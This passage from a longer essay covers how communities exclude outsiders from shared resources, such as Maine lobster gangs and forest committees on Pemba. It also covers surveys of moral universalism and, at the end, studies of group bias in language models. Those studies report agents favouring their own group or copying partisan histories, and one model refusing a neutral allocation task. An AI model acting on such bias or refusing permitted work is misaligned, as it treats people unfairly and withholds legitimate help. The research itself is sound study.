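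Cox and colleagues examined 91 studies and coded 77 cases. For each case, they recorded whether each principle was present and whether the resource was well managed over the long term. A case fits a principle if the principle was present and management succeeded, or if the principle was absent and management failed. Many cases lacked enough information on some principles, so the totals differ by principle.

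| Principle | Cases that fit | Cases that don't |
|---|---|---|
| 1A. Clear boundaries on users | 53 | 10 |
| 1B. Clear boundaries on the resource | 29 | 13 |
| 2A. Rules suit local conditions | 25 | 5 |
| 2B. Users benefit in proportion to what they put in | 20 | 2 |
| 3. Most people affected by the rules can help change them | 36 | 13 |
| 4A. Monitors check the resource and its users | 50 | 13 |
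| 4B. The monitors are users or answer to them | 35 | 3 |
| 5. Penalties depend on the seriousness of the offence | 25 | 11 |
| 6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply | 32 | 10 |
| 7. The government lets users make their own rules | 35 | 16 |
| 8. Governance has several layers | 34 | 17 |

Of the 39 cases with clear boundaries on who could use the resource, 31 succeeded (79 per cent), compared with 2 of the 24 without them (8 per cent). Of the 31 cases with clear boundaries on the resource itself, 22 succeeded (71 per cent), compared with 4 of the 11 without them (36 per cent). Clear boundaries on users therefore seem to matter more than clear boundaries on the resource.

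These numbers don't prove that boundaries cause success, because a community that already works well together may find it easier to agree on who belongs. Cox and colleagues mention a similar problem with guards in India, where one study found that villages hired guards because their forests were in poor condition. "Success" here refers to how well a community managed its resource, so a village that saved its forest by driving out herders would count as a success, whatever happened to the herders.

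The first principle also drew more criticism than any other, most of it theoretical. Critics thought it too rigid, especially for people who move around. Herders in the Sahel, for example, have overlapping zones that several groups manage jointly, and areas where they negotiate access case by case. These critics wanted boundaries to be more flexible, not abolished.

A later review of African cases, *Determinants of Community Participation in Collective Management of Natural Resources*, shows that people may reject a boundary or rule even when it is clear. Herders in one Tanzanian wildlife area rejected the formal grazing rules in favour of customary ones. In three Namibian conservancies, people continued subsistence hunting despite strict rules against poaching because they considered it a birthright.

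### The lobster gangs of Maine

The anthropologist James Acheson spent decades studying lobster fishing in Maine, where the law required only a state licence to set traps. In practice, a fisherman also had to join the group that fished from his harbour, known as a harbour gang. Waring and Acheson (2017), in *Evidence of cultural group selection in territorial lobstering in Maine*, describe gangs of eight to about 50 boats, each defending a territory that usually covers less than 100 square miles. Lobsters don't move far, so a gang that leaves some on the seabed has a good chance of catching them later.

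Gangs are most likely to admit someone who comes from a local family, has relatives in the business, started as a teenager with a few traps and supports the local norms. They treat a newcomer more roughly if he has another income and starts with many traps, and they may never accept him. Island gangs are stricter than most mainland gangs, and some require a member's family to own land on the island.

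Lobster gangs first warn intruders, then tamper with their traps or destroy them. *Capturing the Commons* describes a system that the state did not recognise and that depended on acts the government considered illegal. Victims of trap cutting often retaliate. Around 1960, fishermen from the upper part of Muscongus Bay began setting traps at its mouth, where other gangs fished. After years of trap cutting on both sides, the newcomers won a share of the area. *Violence flares in lobstermen’s dispute*, an older Bangor Daily News report from Casco Bay, describes a feud in which two fishermen ended up in the harbour, someone brandished a gun and several men lost traps worth thousands of dollars.

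A fisherman who cuts an intruder's lines is cooperating with his gang, because he risks prosecution and injury while the whole gang enjoys a less crowded territory. This may resemble parochial altruism, though he may only want the intruder to leave. He may also feel some ill will, since people in neighbouring harbours often hold negative stereotypes of one another.

It is hard to say how much the territories helped catches. Petersen reports in *The Lobster Gangs of Maine in a changing fishery* that landings rose from 1985 and passed 132 million pounds in 2016. Petersen thinks the fishermen's conservation ethic and self-regulation probably explain why the fishery has lasted. Waring and Acheson also credit favourable natural conditions and laws, such as a ban on selling very small and very large lobsters. Exclusive territories were not enough on their own to prevent declines. The gangs date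 from around 1900, yet catches fell sharply in 1919, and nearly a third of lobstermen left the trade between 1928 and 1932, when prices were also low.

There is better evidence that boundaries help insiders restrain themselves. From the 1950s, fishermen within most gangs competed by setting more traps, which raised everyone's costs and left fewer lobsters per trap. Many wanted a legal limit, but fishermen in the north-east preferred 400 traps and those in the south 1,600, and bills failed in 17 consecutive legislatures. In the 1970s, four island gangs set their own limits. All four already defended their territories up to the edge, so outsiders could not fill the space that members gave up. A limit of 475 traps on Swan's Island cut costs and raised incomes. The islands' communities were also small and close-knit, which would have made any agreement easier, so we can't credit the boundaries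 alone.

The people who lost access were mainly fishermen from the mainland. In 1984, the state made the waters around Swan's Island a conservation zone and barred mainland boats. Around Monhegan Island, a lot of gear was destroyed and one Monhegan boat was sunk in a conflict with mainland fishermen. In 1998, a new law closed the waters within two miles of the island to boats from other harbours. The higher incomes on Swan's Island benefit insiders, but to know whether the closure made fishermen as a whole better off, we would also need to know what the mainland boats could catch elsewhere.

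Some of these boundaries have since weakened. A student thesis by Cardoso links declining respect for territorial lines to the growing number of fishermen and a change in values. Some lobstermen now follow the lobsters further offshore in winter, where they tolerate captains from other harbours.

### Protecting one forest at the expense of the next

The islanders of Maine kept outsiders away from their lobsters. A community can also harm outsiders by protecting its own resource while continuing to harvest elsewhere. Andrews, Hillis and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive responses to inter-group competition over natural resources*, call this *leakage* and note that researchers have often measured it but have paid little attention to the people it harms.

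In *Long-distance social relationships can both undercut and promote local natural resource management*, Pisor, Borgerhoff Mulder and Smith (2024) describe leakage on Pemba, a Tanzanian island where a programme called REDD+ promised communities money for reducing carbon emissions from deforestation. Wards that joined set up committees to patrol their forests and fine people for illegal cutting. Residents of strict wards were tempted to cut wood in neighbouring wards with weak protection or none, often with help from friends or relatives there.

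Suppose a ward used to cut 100 trees a year in its own forest. Under its new rules it cuts none there, but its residents take 60 a year from the neighbouring forest. The ward's committee can report that it has stopped all cutting in its forest, though cutting across the two forests has fallen by only 40 trees a year and the neighbours lose 60 more. If the neighbours then start patrolling too, some of the cutting may move to a third ward.

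The neighbours' losses can also weaken their own restraint, because there is little point in sparing a tree that someone else will steal. Communities on Pemba that suffered more theft did more to guard their forests against outsiders but less to limit their own members' cutting. Pisor and colleagues add that if leakage is severe enough, the committees may fail.

Leakage can also lead neighbouring communities to protect their own forests. In *Cultural group selection and the design of REDD+*, Andrews and Borgerhoff Mulder (2017) asked whether the design of REDD+ might lead communities to adopt sustainable management voluntarily. Pisor and colleagues report that the number of wards with forest agreements, or seeking them, kept growing even though the carbon payments never arrived. This was partly because wards that had lost trees to their neighbours wanted patrols of their own. In one case,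 two neighbouring wards that had been stealing from each other formed a joint committee and combined their patrols, and both forests improved.

### When a group can't keep others out

Defenders of exclusion can point to a group of divers in the Gulf of California who set up reserves around an island. *Lack of Cross-Scale Linkages Reduces Robustness of Community-Based Fisheries Management* reports that the reserves did well at first, but their success soon attracted boats from more than 300 kilometres away. The divers had no right to expel anyone because the government had not formally recognised the reserves. They confronted the newcomers at least three times and considered using force, but decided against it because of the legal consequences. Eventually, the local divers who had fished there most went back to fishing the reserves themselves before the outsiders could take everything.

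The divers had conserved the resource but could not keep the benefit. A group that expects this from the start has little reason to conserve, and later users lose too, including outsiders who might one day have bought or been granted a share. This is a strong argument for letting groups exclude people, but it justifies some kinds of exclusion better than others.

| What the group does | What outsiders lose | Example |
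|---|---|---|
| Turns away people who never had a claim | A chance to use the resource | Distant boats at the Gulf reserves, had the divers been able to stop them |
| Removes people who had a claim | Something they already relied on | Villagers who lose common land to enclosure |
| Moves its own harvesting elsewhere | Part of their own resource | Wood cutting in neighbouring wards on Pemba |
| Attacks people who cross the boundary | Property or safety | Trap cutting in Maine |

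Turning away the distant boats would be easiest to defend, since they had no history at the reserves and came because other people's restraint had worked. People with an older claim have a much stronger case. *A Model of Enclosures* (2023), a study of the shift from shared to private land, notes that existing users often resist privatisation and demand compensation for the access they lose. In the bay with ten local boats, excluding the two visitors raises the locals' catch by about 950 tonnes over 20 years and lowers the visitors' by 315, so the locals could compensate them in full and still gain. Locals who can compensate the visitors but refuse can't be doing so to save the fish.

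Saving the resource doesn't excuse leakage, because the damage only moves elsewhere. Attacks may protect the resource by deterring intruders, but they harm people far more than a lost catch would, and they provoke retaliation. It can also be hard to tell which kind of exclusion is happening. The Monhegan islanders regarded mainland fishermen as intruders on their territory, while the mainlanders could reply that the law had required only a licence.

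### Who gets to be an insider

Critics of exclusion argue that the people who draw a boundary usually have power already, so the boundary may follow caste, sex or wealth instead of need or careful use. The requirement to own land on some Maine islands, for example, ties the boundary to property. In Tanzania, the outsiders are often herders. CELEP's *Pastoral grazing in Tanzania’s village land forest reserves* (2026), a notice from a network that supports East African herders, summarises research on laws, policies and political speeches. The research found that national politicians portray grazing as a problem in every kind of forest and treat herders as "the other".

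Gangs can give practical reasons for some of their preferences. A man whose relatives live in the harbour has more to lose if he breaks the rules. Cox and colleagues cite work showing that users who depend less on a resource have less at stake in cooperating, which is a reason to be wary of newcomers with other incomes. But these reasons would also lead a gang to reject a poor fisherman from another harbour who depends entirely on lobsters and would willingly follow a trap limit. Family connections may be an easy way to guess whom to trust, but wrong guesses harm the people the gang turns away.

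Ostrom's third principle gives a say to most people "affected by the operational rules". An excluded herder is affected, but in practice the recognised users usually make the rules. The two cases that Cox and colleagues use to illustrate the principle involve water users in Japan and village residents in Tanzania. Cox and colleagues also report a worry that powerful locals or officials can take control of participation that exists on paper. Giving every affected person a vote would go too far, since the distant boats in the Gulf could then vote to open the reserves.

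### Adding a layer above the boundary

Ostrom's eighth principle offers a compromise called *nesting*, in which local groups keep their boundaries but belong to a larger body that coordinates them and can settle disputes between them. On Pemba, an organisation called JUMIJAZA coordinates the ward committees, so a ward that loses trees to its neighbours can ask it for help. Among the cases that Cox and colleagues coded, 27 of 40 with several layers of organisation succeeded, compared with 4 of 11 without. This is the weakest result for any of the principles, and the difference falls just short of conventional statistical significance.

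In 1995, a Maine law divided the coast into seven lobster-fishing zones. The licence holders in each zone elect a council, which can propose trap limits and some other rules. If two thirds of voters approve a rule, the state enforces it. Within three years, every zone had adopted a limit of between 600 and 800 traps. Fishermen from different zones then quarrelled over how many traps they could set in each other's waters. The state capped the number at 49 per cent of a fisherman's traps, which settled only some of the disputes, and later created buffer zones where fishermen from both sides could work. Fishermen could now appeal to an official in disputes that might once have led them to cut one another's lines.

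Nesting works less well for people who belong to no group in the system. Only licence holders elect the zone councils, and by 2017 all but one zone had limited entry, so people who want to start fishing have no vote on the rule that keeps them out. A higher layer can also undermine a useful boundary. Pisor and colleagues report that local fishing associations in Tanzania could once exclude boats from other areas, but since 2019 a licence issued on the coast has allowed its holder to fish anywhere in the country's Indian Ocean waters.

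Higher levels of government may also fail to resolve these conflicts. At Chilika Lake in India, people from outside the traditional fishing communities began competing with them in the 1990s, and in 1999 the conflict led to the shooting of four people. The national government stepped in to mediate, but an account that Cox and colleagues cite found that this had not yet proved workable. Herders who lose their grazing to a village forest reserve in Tanzania can expect little help from national politicians who already regard grazing as the problem.

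## Moral universalism: how far concern for others extends

Rules about who may fish a bay or graze a forest set one boundary for a whole group, but people also have boundaries of their own. Most people care more about relatives and neighbours than about strangers, though the difference is large for some and hardly exists for others. *Moral universalism* means giving strangers the same weight as people close to oneself. Economists call the opposite outlook particularist or communal.

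### Slope and level

Suppose Ann gives €10 to a neighbour and €10 to a stranger, while Ben gives €40 to the neighbour and €20 to the stranger. Ben is more generous to both, so the stranger is better off with him. But Ann is more universalist, because she gives both the same amount while Ben gives his neighbour twice as much as the stranger.

Generosity is how much a person cares about others overall, and universalism is how little that concern declines with social distance. *Moral Boundaries* (Enke 2023) reviews research that treats the two separately. On this view, universalists are no more or less moral than other people. Given the same total concern for others, they treat strangers better than particularists do, but treat friends less well.

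To measure the slope without the height, researchers have people divide a fixed sum between two others and keep none of it. Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden (2025), in *Universalism*, work out what such a split shows. If each doubling of a recipient's money counts as an equal improvement, then

share given to the neighbour = weight on the neighbour ÷ (weight on the neighbour + weight on the stranger)

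With weights of 0.4 and 0.2, Ben gives the neighbour two thirds of the money. Ann, with weights of 0.1 and 0.1, splits it equally. If Ben cared half as much about both people, he would still give the neighbour two thirds.

### Sixteen ways to split $100

Enke, Rodríguez-Padilla and Zimmermann (2021), in *Moral Universalism*, based a survey on this idea. They first asked 400 people which groups people identify with most, and used the most common answers. In 2019, 6,591 Americans then divided an imaginary $100 between two people, 16 times. The researchers told them to assume that both people had the same income and that neither would learn who had sent the money.

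| Part of the score | Splits | Closer person | More distant person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic | 10 | An American from the respondent's extended family, neighbourhood, workplace or club, a friend of the family, or someone of the same age, race, religion, politics or hobbies | Any American |
| Foreign | 1 | Any American | Anyone in the world |
| Global | 5 | Someone anywhere with the same language, religion, ethnic background, values or occupation | Anyone in the world |

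Enke and colleagues averaged the amounts given to the more distant person in each part, then averaged the three results, so the single foreign question counts as much as the ten domestic ones together. Someone who gives the more distant person an average of $42 in the domestic splits, $30 in the foreign one and $42 in the global ones scores 38. A score of 0 means the closer person always got everything, and 50 means the two got equal amounts on average. Respondents also divided 100 "trust points" between the same pairs to show whom they trusted more.

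The researchers left out close family and close friends because a pilot had shown that people hardly differed in how they treated these groups. A respondent can therefore score 50 and still put her own children first.

The closer person received about 62 of every 100 dollars or trust points. Differences between respondents in their average split accounted for 31 per cent of the variation in answers, and differences between the groups for only 8 per cent. Enke and colleagues conclude that universalism is a fairly general trait, so that someone who favours relatives usually favours people of her own race too. But a larger share of the variation, 36 per cent, came from particular people favouring particular groups, such as one respondent's attachment to her church.

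The researchers tested stability on a smaller set of five groups. People's answers to the imaginary-money questions correlated at 0.50 with their real-money choices a week earlier or later, even after a correction for measurement error. When people made the real-money choices twice, the correlation was 0.45. Imaginary money therefore seems to work as well as real money, but the stability is modest and much lower than the slider task's for social value orientation.

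### Doubts about the strangers

Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne (2026), in *How to properly measure moral universalism*, argue that telling people to assume equal incomes doesn't remove economic considerations. The same number of dollars buys more in Ethiopia than in the United States. A respondent who wants both people to benefit equally might therefore give more to the American, and the survey would count this as favouritism. Two people with the same income can also differ in wealth or in standing in their own countries. For example, $20,000 a year is low for an American and very high for a Ugandan.

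Their other main objection is that the stranger may not be an outsider. About 70 per cent of Americans are Christian, so a Christian who divides $100 between a fellow Christian and "a random American" is probably dividing it between two Christians. Suppose she gives Christians four times the weight of other people. She would give $20 to a recipient she knew was not Christian. But the random American has an average weight of 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.1, so she gives him 3.1 ÷ 7.1 of the money, or about $44. She looks nearly universalist because her group is large. People from majorities may therefore seem more universalist than people from minorities with the same attitudes, which makes comparisons between the groups risky.

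Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne suggest describing the stranger as someone outside the group and giving both people the same standard of living. They don't claim that the results would change.

### Donations, friends and politics

Respondents also reported their donations over the past year. For each extra dollar that a respondent gave the more distant person in the survey, donations to local religious organisations were 4.9 per cent lower and donations to global charities 0.9 per cent higher. Total donations were only weakly related to universalism, and the relationship disappeared after the researchers controlled for age, income and other characteristics. This is consistent with universalism affecting who gets the money more than how much people give.

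These were people's own reports, but there is also evidence from actual gifts. On the American website DonorsChoose, schoolteachers ask for money for classroom projects and donors can choose a school anywhere in the country. Enke, Fisman and colleagues (2024), in *Universalism and Political Representation*, measured how steeply giving from each congressional district fell with distance. In some districts people gave as much to faraway schools as to nearby ones. These districts also voted more for the Democrats. We can't tell from district averages whether the donors themselves voted Democratic.

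Universalists reported fewer friends and acquaintances, met friends less often and felt lonelier, but they gave and received about as much help in their communities as other people did. These answers are consistent with communitarian philosophers' long-standing warning that universalism isolates people. However, having few friends could also make people more universalist, since they may have less reason to favour those around them.

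The link with politics is stronger. Enke, Rodríguez-Padilla and Zimmermann (2022), in *Moral Universalism and the Structure of Ideology*, surveyed about 11,000 people in Australia, France, Germany, Sweden and the United States. In all five countries, people who wanted to spend more on foreign aid, welfare and the environment tended to want less spent on the army, the police and border control. Universalism was a better predictor of which set of policies people favored than income, wealth or education.

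The researchers then varied who would benefit. Right-wing respondents were less keen than left-wing ones on redistributing local taxes across the whole country, but equally keen on redistributing them within the community that had paid them. People who vote against national welfare may therefore care as much about the poor who live nearby as people who vote for it do.

### Sixty countries

Cappelen and colleagues put a shorter version of the survey into the Gallup World Poll, which reached 63,788 people in 60 countries in 2020 and early 2021. Each respondent divided the local equivalent of $1,000 three times. Two of the splits were between a stranger from the respondent's own country and someone closer, such as a relative, a friend or a person of the same religion. The third was between a compatriot and someone from anywhere in the world. The instructions said that the two people had the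 same standard of living, which is close to what Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne recommend.

| Average split | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Everything to the closer person | 6% |
| More to the closer person, but not everything | 60% |
| Equal | 27% |
| More to the more distant person | 7% |

The average share for the more distant person ranged from about 26 per cent in China, India and Israel to 46 per cent in Ethiopia. But people differed far more within countries than between them, as in the 42-nation study of cooperation games. Country explains only 8.4 per cent of the variation between individuals, though some of the rest must be noise, because each person answered only three questions.

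Rich Western countries were not unusually universalist, contrary to what many researchers expected. Average income had a slightly negative correlation with universalism (−0.24), partly because several African countries scored high. Western Europeans were particularly even-handed between compatriots and foreigners, while people in East Asia, North Africa and the Middle East were more even-handed when both recipients lived in their own country. Older people and men were less universalist in rich and poor countries alike. Graduates and people in big cities were more universalist in the rich West and less so in poorer countries. Universalism was only weakly related to people's political views in poorer countries.

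Some respondents seem to have answered backwards. Among people who gave the more distant person up to half of the money, those who gave more were also more likely to have helped a stranger in the past month. Among people who gave more than half, the relationship reversed, and the typical person in this group gave the more distant person everything. Cappelen and colleagues decided that many of these answers were mistakes and swapped the two amounts for 6.8 per cent of respondents. Nearly all of their results were similar without the change.

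### Why societies might differ

Most explanations assume that people's morals adapt to whom they need to work with. A family that depends on cousins for labour, loans and protection benefits more from loyalty to them than from fairness to strangers. Enke made this argument about kinship in 2019. In the same year, Schulz and colleagues argued that the medieval Western Church had broken up Europe's extended families, leaving Europeans more open to strangers. Irrigation might have an effect like kinship's, since farmers who share canals have to cooperate closely with their neighbours.

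Cappelen and colleagues compared their country scores with data on each of these:

| Feature of the country | Correlation with universalism | After allowing for average income |
|---|---|---|
| Tight extended families among ancestors | −0.18 | −0.42 |
| Cousin marriage today | −0.32 | −0.44 |
| Share of Christians | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Irrigation among ancestors | −0.33 | −0.38 |

All four point in the expected direction. The main objection is that they can't show what caused what, as Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge. The correlation with ancestral kinship can be distinguished from chance only after they control for income. Neighbouring countries also share much of their history, so 60 countries provide fewer than 60 independent tests. The share of Christians today is a poor test of the theory about the Church, because the medieval Western Church had no part in the family life of Ethiopia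 or Zambia, which are among the most universalist countries in the survey.

Another explanation is contact with strangers through trade. According to the IMF's *Reconnecting Morality with Political Economy* (2025), market dealings among strangers foster cooperation and trust beyond personal ties. Buchan and colleagues argued in 2009 that globalization has a related effect, with people who have more connections across borders cooperating more readily with people elsewhere in the world. One objection is that people who already trust strangers are more likely to trade with them, move to a city or make friends abroad.

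If dealing with strangers made people universalist, we might expect city dwellers and rich countries to score higher everywhere in the global survey, but they don't. This further weakens the simplest version of the theory without refuting it, because income and city life are only rough proxies for market contact.

The best attempt to isolate a cause concerns democracy. Countries became democratic at different times, so whether the young or the old have spent more of their lives under democracy varies by country. Cappelen and colleagues found that, among people of the same age and allowing for their country, those with more experience of democracy were more universalist. A lifetime under the most democratic institutions rather than the least democratic would add about 4 points out of 100. Migrants from more democratic countries also scored higher than other migrants to the same country. However,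 the result across age groups is the main one that depends on the swapped answers, and it is not statistically significant with the original answers.

### Are communal values a defect?

In 2018, the leader of a German soup kitchen announced that it would stop serving Syrian refugees because it could no longer feed everyone. He called the Germans "our people". Enke points out that the man could hardly have been selfish, since he had led the kitchen as a volunteer for 12 years. He and his critics disagreed about who he should help.

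The words "universal" and "parochial" make the parochial side sound immature. Peter Singer's picture of an expanding circle, in which people's concern spreads from the family to the nation and finally to everyone, can encourage this reading. Defenders of communal values reply that many duties come from relationships. On this view, a man who skips his daughter's operation to help a stranger's child has let down someone entitled to rely on him, rather than risen above favouritism. John Rawls thought that cooperating under fair shared institutions creates obligations to fellow citizens that people don't have to foreigners. Michael Sandel and other communitarians add that people who owe everyone the same may not belong to any community.

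Many people who favour insiders seem to think they are doing right. Cappelen and colleagues asked half of their respondents to make the split they considered morally right. This half gave the closer person, on average, only 0.6 points out of 100 less than the other half, who gave about 63. Telling respondents that both recipients were equally good people made no significant difference either. These answers show what people believe their duties are, but people may find moral reasons for what they already wanted to do.

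The strongest objection to communal values is that some groups are richer than others. Suppose two villages each have ten people in need and help only their own. If both raise €100, everyone in need gets €10. If one raises €180 and the other €20, people in need get €18 in the first village and €2 in the second, even though nobody has been unkind. Being born in the poorer village isn't a reason to get less. The richer villagers have a duty to their neighbours, but it doesn't follow that they owe the others nothing.

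The universalist and communitarian views overlap. A universalist can want parents to put their own children first, because children do better with someone who is responsible for them. A communitarian can accept that strangers have a claim to some help. The soup kitchen leader's reason mixed two grounds for a claim, relationship and nationality. Regular visitors who had relied on the kitchen for years had a claim based on a relationship, but a German who came for the first time did not. By 2018 some of the Syrians may have been regulars too.

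On balance, putting the people closest to us first seems defensible when we are deciding whom to help, but it is much harder to defend when we are deciding whom we may hurt. For example, a parent may buy her own child's lunch before a stranger's, but she may not steal the stranger's lunch to feed her child.

### What splitting a fixed sum leaves out

In these surveys, giving more to one person means giving less to the other. Suppose Cara, Dan and Eva each give a neighbour the whole $100 and a stranger nothing, and someone then asks them two more questions.

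| | Cara | Dan | Eva |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the stranger, out of $100 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Would take $50 from the stranger for the neighbour | no | yes | yes |
| Would pay $5 to destroy $50 of the stranger's money | no | no | yes |

Cara, Dan and Eva all score 0. Cara, like many of the German football fans, will deny help but won't cause a loss. Dan cares only about his neighbour and doesn't mind who bears the loss. Only Eva is hostile. The formula for the split can't tell them apart, because someone who gives the stranger no weight and someone who wishes him harm both give him the least the rules allow. To identify Eva, a researcher has to offer a choice in which hurting the stranger leaves the neighbour or Eva herself with less, as Tajfel's matrices and the maximizing-difference game do.

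A high score doesn't guarantee concern for outsiders either. Someone who cares about nobody has no reason to prefer one recipient to the other, so she may well split the money equally and score 50, the same as someone who cares deeply about both. Respondents also can't keep any of the money, so they never have to choose between a stranger's interests and their own. A seller who splits every sum equally could therefore still fix prices.

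Studies of trust have the same limitation. In *Ancestral Livelihoods and Moral Universalism*, Le Rossignol and Lowes tested an idea from anthropology that moving herds with the seasons made peoples loyal to their own group and hostile to anyone beyond their extended kin. They found that societies with a history of this kind of herding have a larger gap between trust in insiders and trust in outsiders. But the gap can come from unusually high trust in kin or unusually low trust in strangers, and people who distrust strangers may avoid them rather than harm them.

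The global survey's closest question to harm was whether the government should focus on having a strong military. Universalists agreed less often, mainly those who treated compatriots and foreigners more equally. Someone who split equally with a foreigner and someone who gave the foreigner nothing differed by only about a tenth of a point on a four-point scale. Agreement also doesn't necessarily show a willingness to harm outsiders, since a person may want a strong military to attack other countries or to defend her own.

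## Group bias and same-model preference in language models

Researchers now give language models some of the tests that psychologists and economists designed for people. The models complete sentences about "us" and "them", divide points between members of two groups and play the prisoner's dilemma with copies of themselves. The results may reflect separate biases rather than a single in-group bias. A model may write more warmly about "us" without giving an insider extra points, and it may prefer machine-written text to human text without preferring its own.

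### Completing "We are" and "They are"

Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, had 77 language models complete sentences that began with phrases such as "We are". An earlier version with the same title (2023) covered 56 models and explains the measure. For each model, the researchers generated 2,000 sentences beginning with "We are" or "They are", excluding any that failed basic checks of quality and variety. A model shows *in-group solidarity* if its "We are" sentences are more likely to be positive than its "They are" sentences, and *out-group hostility* if its "They are" sentences are more likely to be negative.

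Suppose 600 of a model's 1,000 "We are" sentences are positive, as are 450 of its 1,000 "They are" sentences. The odds of a positive sentence are 600 to 400, or 1.5, for "We are" and 450 to 550, or 0.82, for "They are". The odds are about 1.8 times as high for "We are", so the model shows solidarity.

In the earlier version, 52 of the 56 models showed solidarity and 50 showed hostility. In the full set of 77, nearly all of the base models, trained only to predict text, showed clear bias of both kinds. Only some of the models trained further to follow instructions or suit people's preferences did. Many of the models in the earlier version, such as GPT-3 and Llama 2, are now several generations old, but the pattern has persisted. *Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs with Gendered Pronouns* (2025) collected 297,600 responses from ten Chinese models and found that these models also generally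 wrote more positively about "we" than "they". Again, the difference was often smaller in models trained to follow instructions.

This test can label a model "hostile" even when it writes about "them" no more negatively than about everybody else. For example, a model counts as hostile if 2 per cent of its "We are" sentences are negative and 10 per cent of its sentences about everyone else are. Studies of people have the same problem when they don't include a partner with no group label. Base models also continue a text as a person probably would, and people often write "We are" to introduce their own firm or team. A model can reproduce that habit without favouring any group in its decisions, and nobody gains or loses anything from the sentences.

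### Dividing points between groups of agents

Several research teams have given agents, language models that make decisions in a game or carry out tasks for someone, much the same task as Tajfel's teenagers. The agents kept none of the points. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) tested whether it matters that the agents keep no points, using fifteen models from OpenAI and three from Anthropic.

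Chen placed agents in small societies, usually of eight, and divided each society into two groups with arbitrary names such as Blue and Gold. In each of ten rounds, every agent split ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. Each agent could see a log of what it had given, what it had received and which group everyone belonged to. Chen then had each agent make a series of one-off decisions. In the free version, the agent again split ten points between two others. In the costly version, it could also keep some or all of the points.

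The analysis rests on three quantities:

- favouritism = points to the insider − points to the outsider
- label effect = favouritism when the agent sees group labels − favouritism when it doesn't, with no history in either case
- history effect = favouritism when the agent sees both the labels and the log − favouritism when it sees only the labels

These are the results for seven of the eighteen models:

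| Model | Label effect, giving is free | Label effect, giving is costly | History effect, giving is costly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.23 | 1.84 | 3.77 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.24 | 4.36 | 5.57 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.57 | 2.25 | 7.75 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.62 | 2.73 | 4.45 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.07 |

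Twelve of the fifteen OpenAI models showed a clear label effect when the agent could not keep any points. In those twelve, the median effect fell from about 6 points to about 2 once the agent could keep points. Chen also changed the wording of the first version one phrase at a time. With the original wording, agents gave all ten points to one recipient more than half of the time. That share fell to 25 per cent when Chen deleted a sentence telling the agent that it would receive nothing either way, and to zero when Chen let the agent keep points. Chen concludes that a model is prompted to act out its group membership when it cannot keep points, and that most of this behaviour stops when giving points away leaves it with fewer.

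Part of the drop, though, occurs because agents that keep points have fewer to give away. An agent that keeps six of its ten points can show a favouritism of at most 4. If it gives three points to the insider and one to the outsider, its favouritism is 2, whereas splitting all ten points in the same ratio would give a favouritism of 5. Chen's agents kept between 3.4 and 8.7 points on average when they had no history, depending on the model. The fall from 6 points to 2 therefore overstates how much less partial the agents became, although the disappearance of all-or-nothing splits suggests that they did become less partial.

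*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reports a minimal-group test in which OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B often refused to divide anything by group. In one condition it refused 23.8 per cent of the time, but only 2.5 per cent when given an agreeable personality to play and 1.9 per cent when given a disagreeable one. If a model refuses in the cases where it would otherwise have discriminated, its remaining answers will make it look fairer than it is.

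### Doing what the group was seen to do

Among agents that had to give up their own points to be generous, the ten rounds of play had a larger effect than the labels. The history effect was positive in 13 of the 15 OpenAI models, and between about 3.5 and 8 points in 11 of them. It extended to newcomers who carried a group label but had never played with anyone. Agents with a history also kept far fewer points, at most 2.8 on average in nearly every model. The label and history effects for GPT-5.6 Terra add up to 10 points, so it gave practically everything to the insider.

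To find out what in the agents' history influenced them, Chen replaced the real log with four invented ones. In a partisan log, each group favoured itself. In an even log, everyone split the points equally. In a reversed log, the agent's own group favoured the other group. The fourth log was partisan overall, but the insider the agent now had to consider had been stingy to it, and the outsider had been generous. The table shows favouritism in the costly version, with the labels hidden when the agents decided.

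| Model | Partisan log | Even log | Reversed log | Partisan log, stingy insider, generous outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.97 | 1.15 | −5.04 | 4.31 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8.96 | 0.24 | −9.01 | −8.85 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.61 | 0.02 | −6.72 | −7.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.74 | 0.03 | −5.91 | −4.80 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.83 | 0.00 | −3.23 | −4.02 |

Every model showed almost no favouritism after seeing a log in which its group treated insiders and outsiders evenly, and every model favoured outsiders after seeing a log in which its group did. Chen describes this as conformity, with the agents doing what they had seen their group do. When the group's habits conflicted with one individual's record, the eleven stronger OpenAI models followed the individual's record and the four smallest followed the group.

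GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 look impartial in the first table because they split points evenly from the start. Astra did so in 590 of 592 replies. The agents around it were copies of the same model and also began with even splits, so the log they then read showed even splits. Given an invented partisan log, Astra took sides as readily as many other models. Its favouritism was 0.23 when the partisan log contained only its own past choices and 4.96 when it contained only the other agents' choices. A society of Astra agents could therefore stay even-handed as long as it contained no other models. Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, copied generosity towards the other group but hardly copied favouritism towards its own.

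Conformity may not be the whole explanation. In the partisan log, insiders had also been more generous to the agent itself, so an agent that returned individuals' generosity would have behaved in much the same way. Reciprocity seems to matter a great deal to the stronger models. When Chen hid the labels and gave the two recipients new names in the fourth log, favouritism fell to about zero in 14 of the 15 OpenAI models, because the agents could no longer tell who had done what. But reciprocity can't explain why they also favoured newcomers with the right label, who had never given anyone anything.

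The effects also depend on how Chen phrased the task. Rewriting it in plain prose reduced GPT-4.1 mini's history effect from 3.77 to −0.10, but the nine stronger OpenAI models showed a history effect under every wording. The evidence on Anthropic's models is more limited because Chen ran only six of the tests on them, with eight societies for each.

Like Corr and colleagues' games, these tasks measured favouritism rather than harm, because an agent could not take anything from an outsider. In another experiment, Chen had the other group exclude, blame and rob the agent's group for five rounds. This had no general effect on favouritism, which rose in some models (by 2.4 points in GPT-4o) and fell in others (by 2 points in GPT-5.1).

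### When the other group is human

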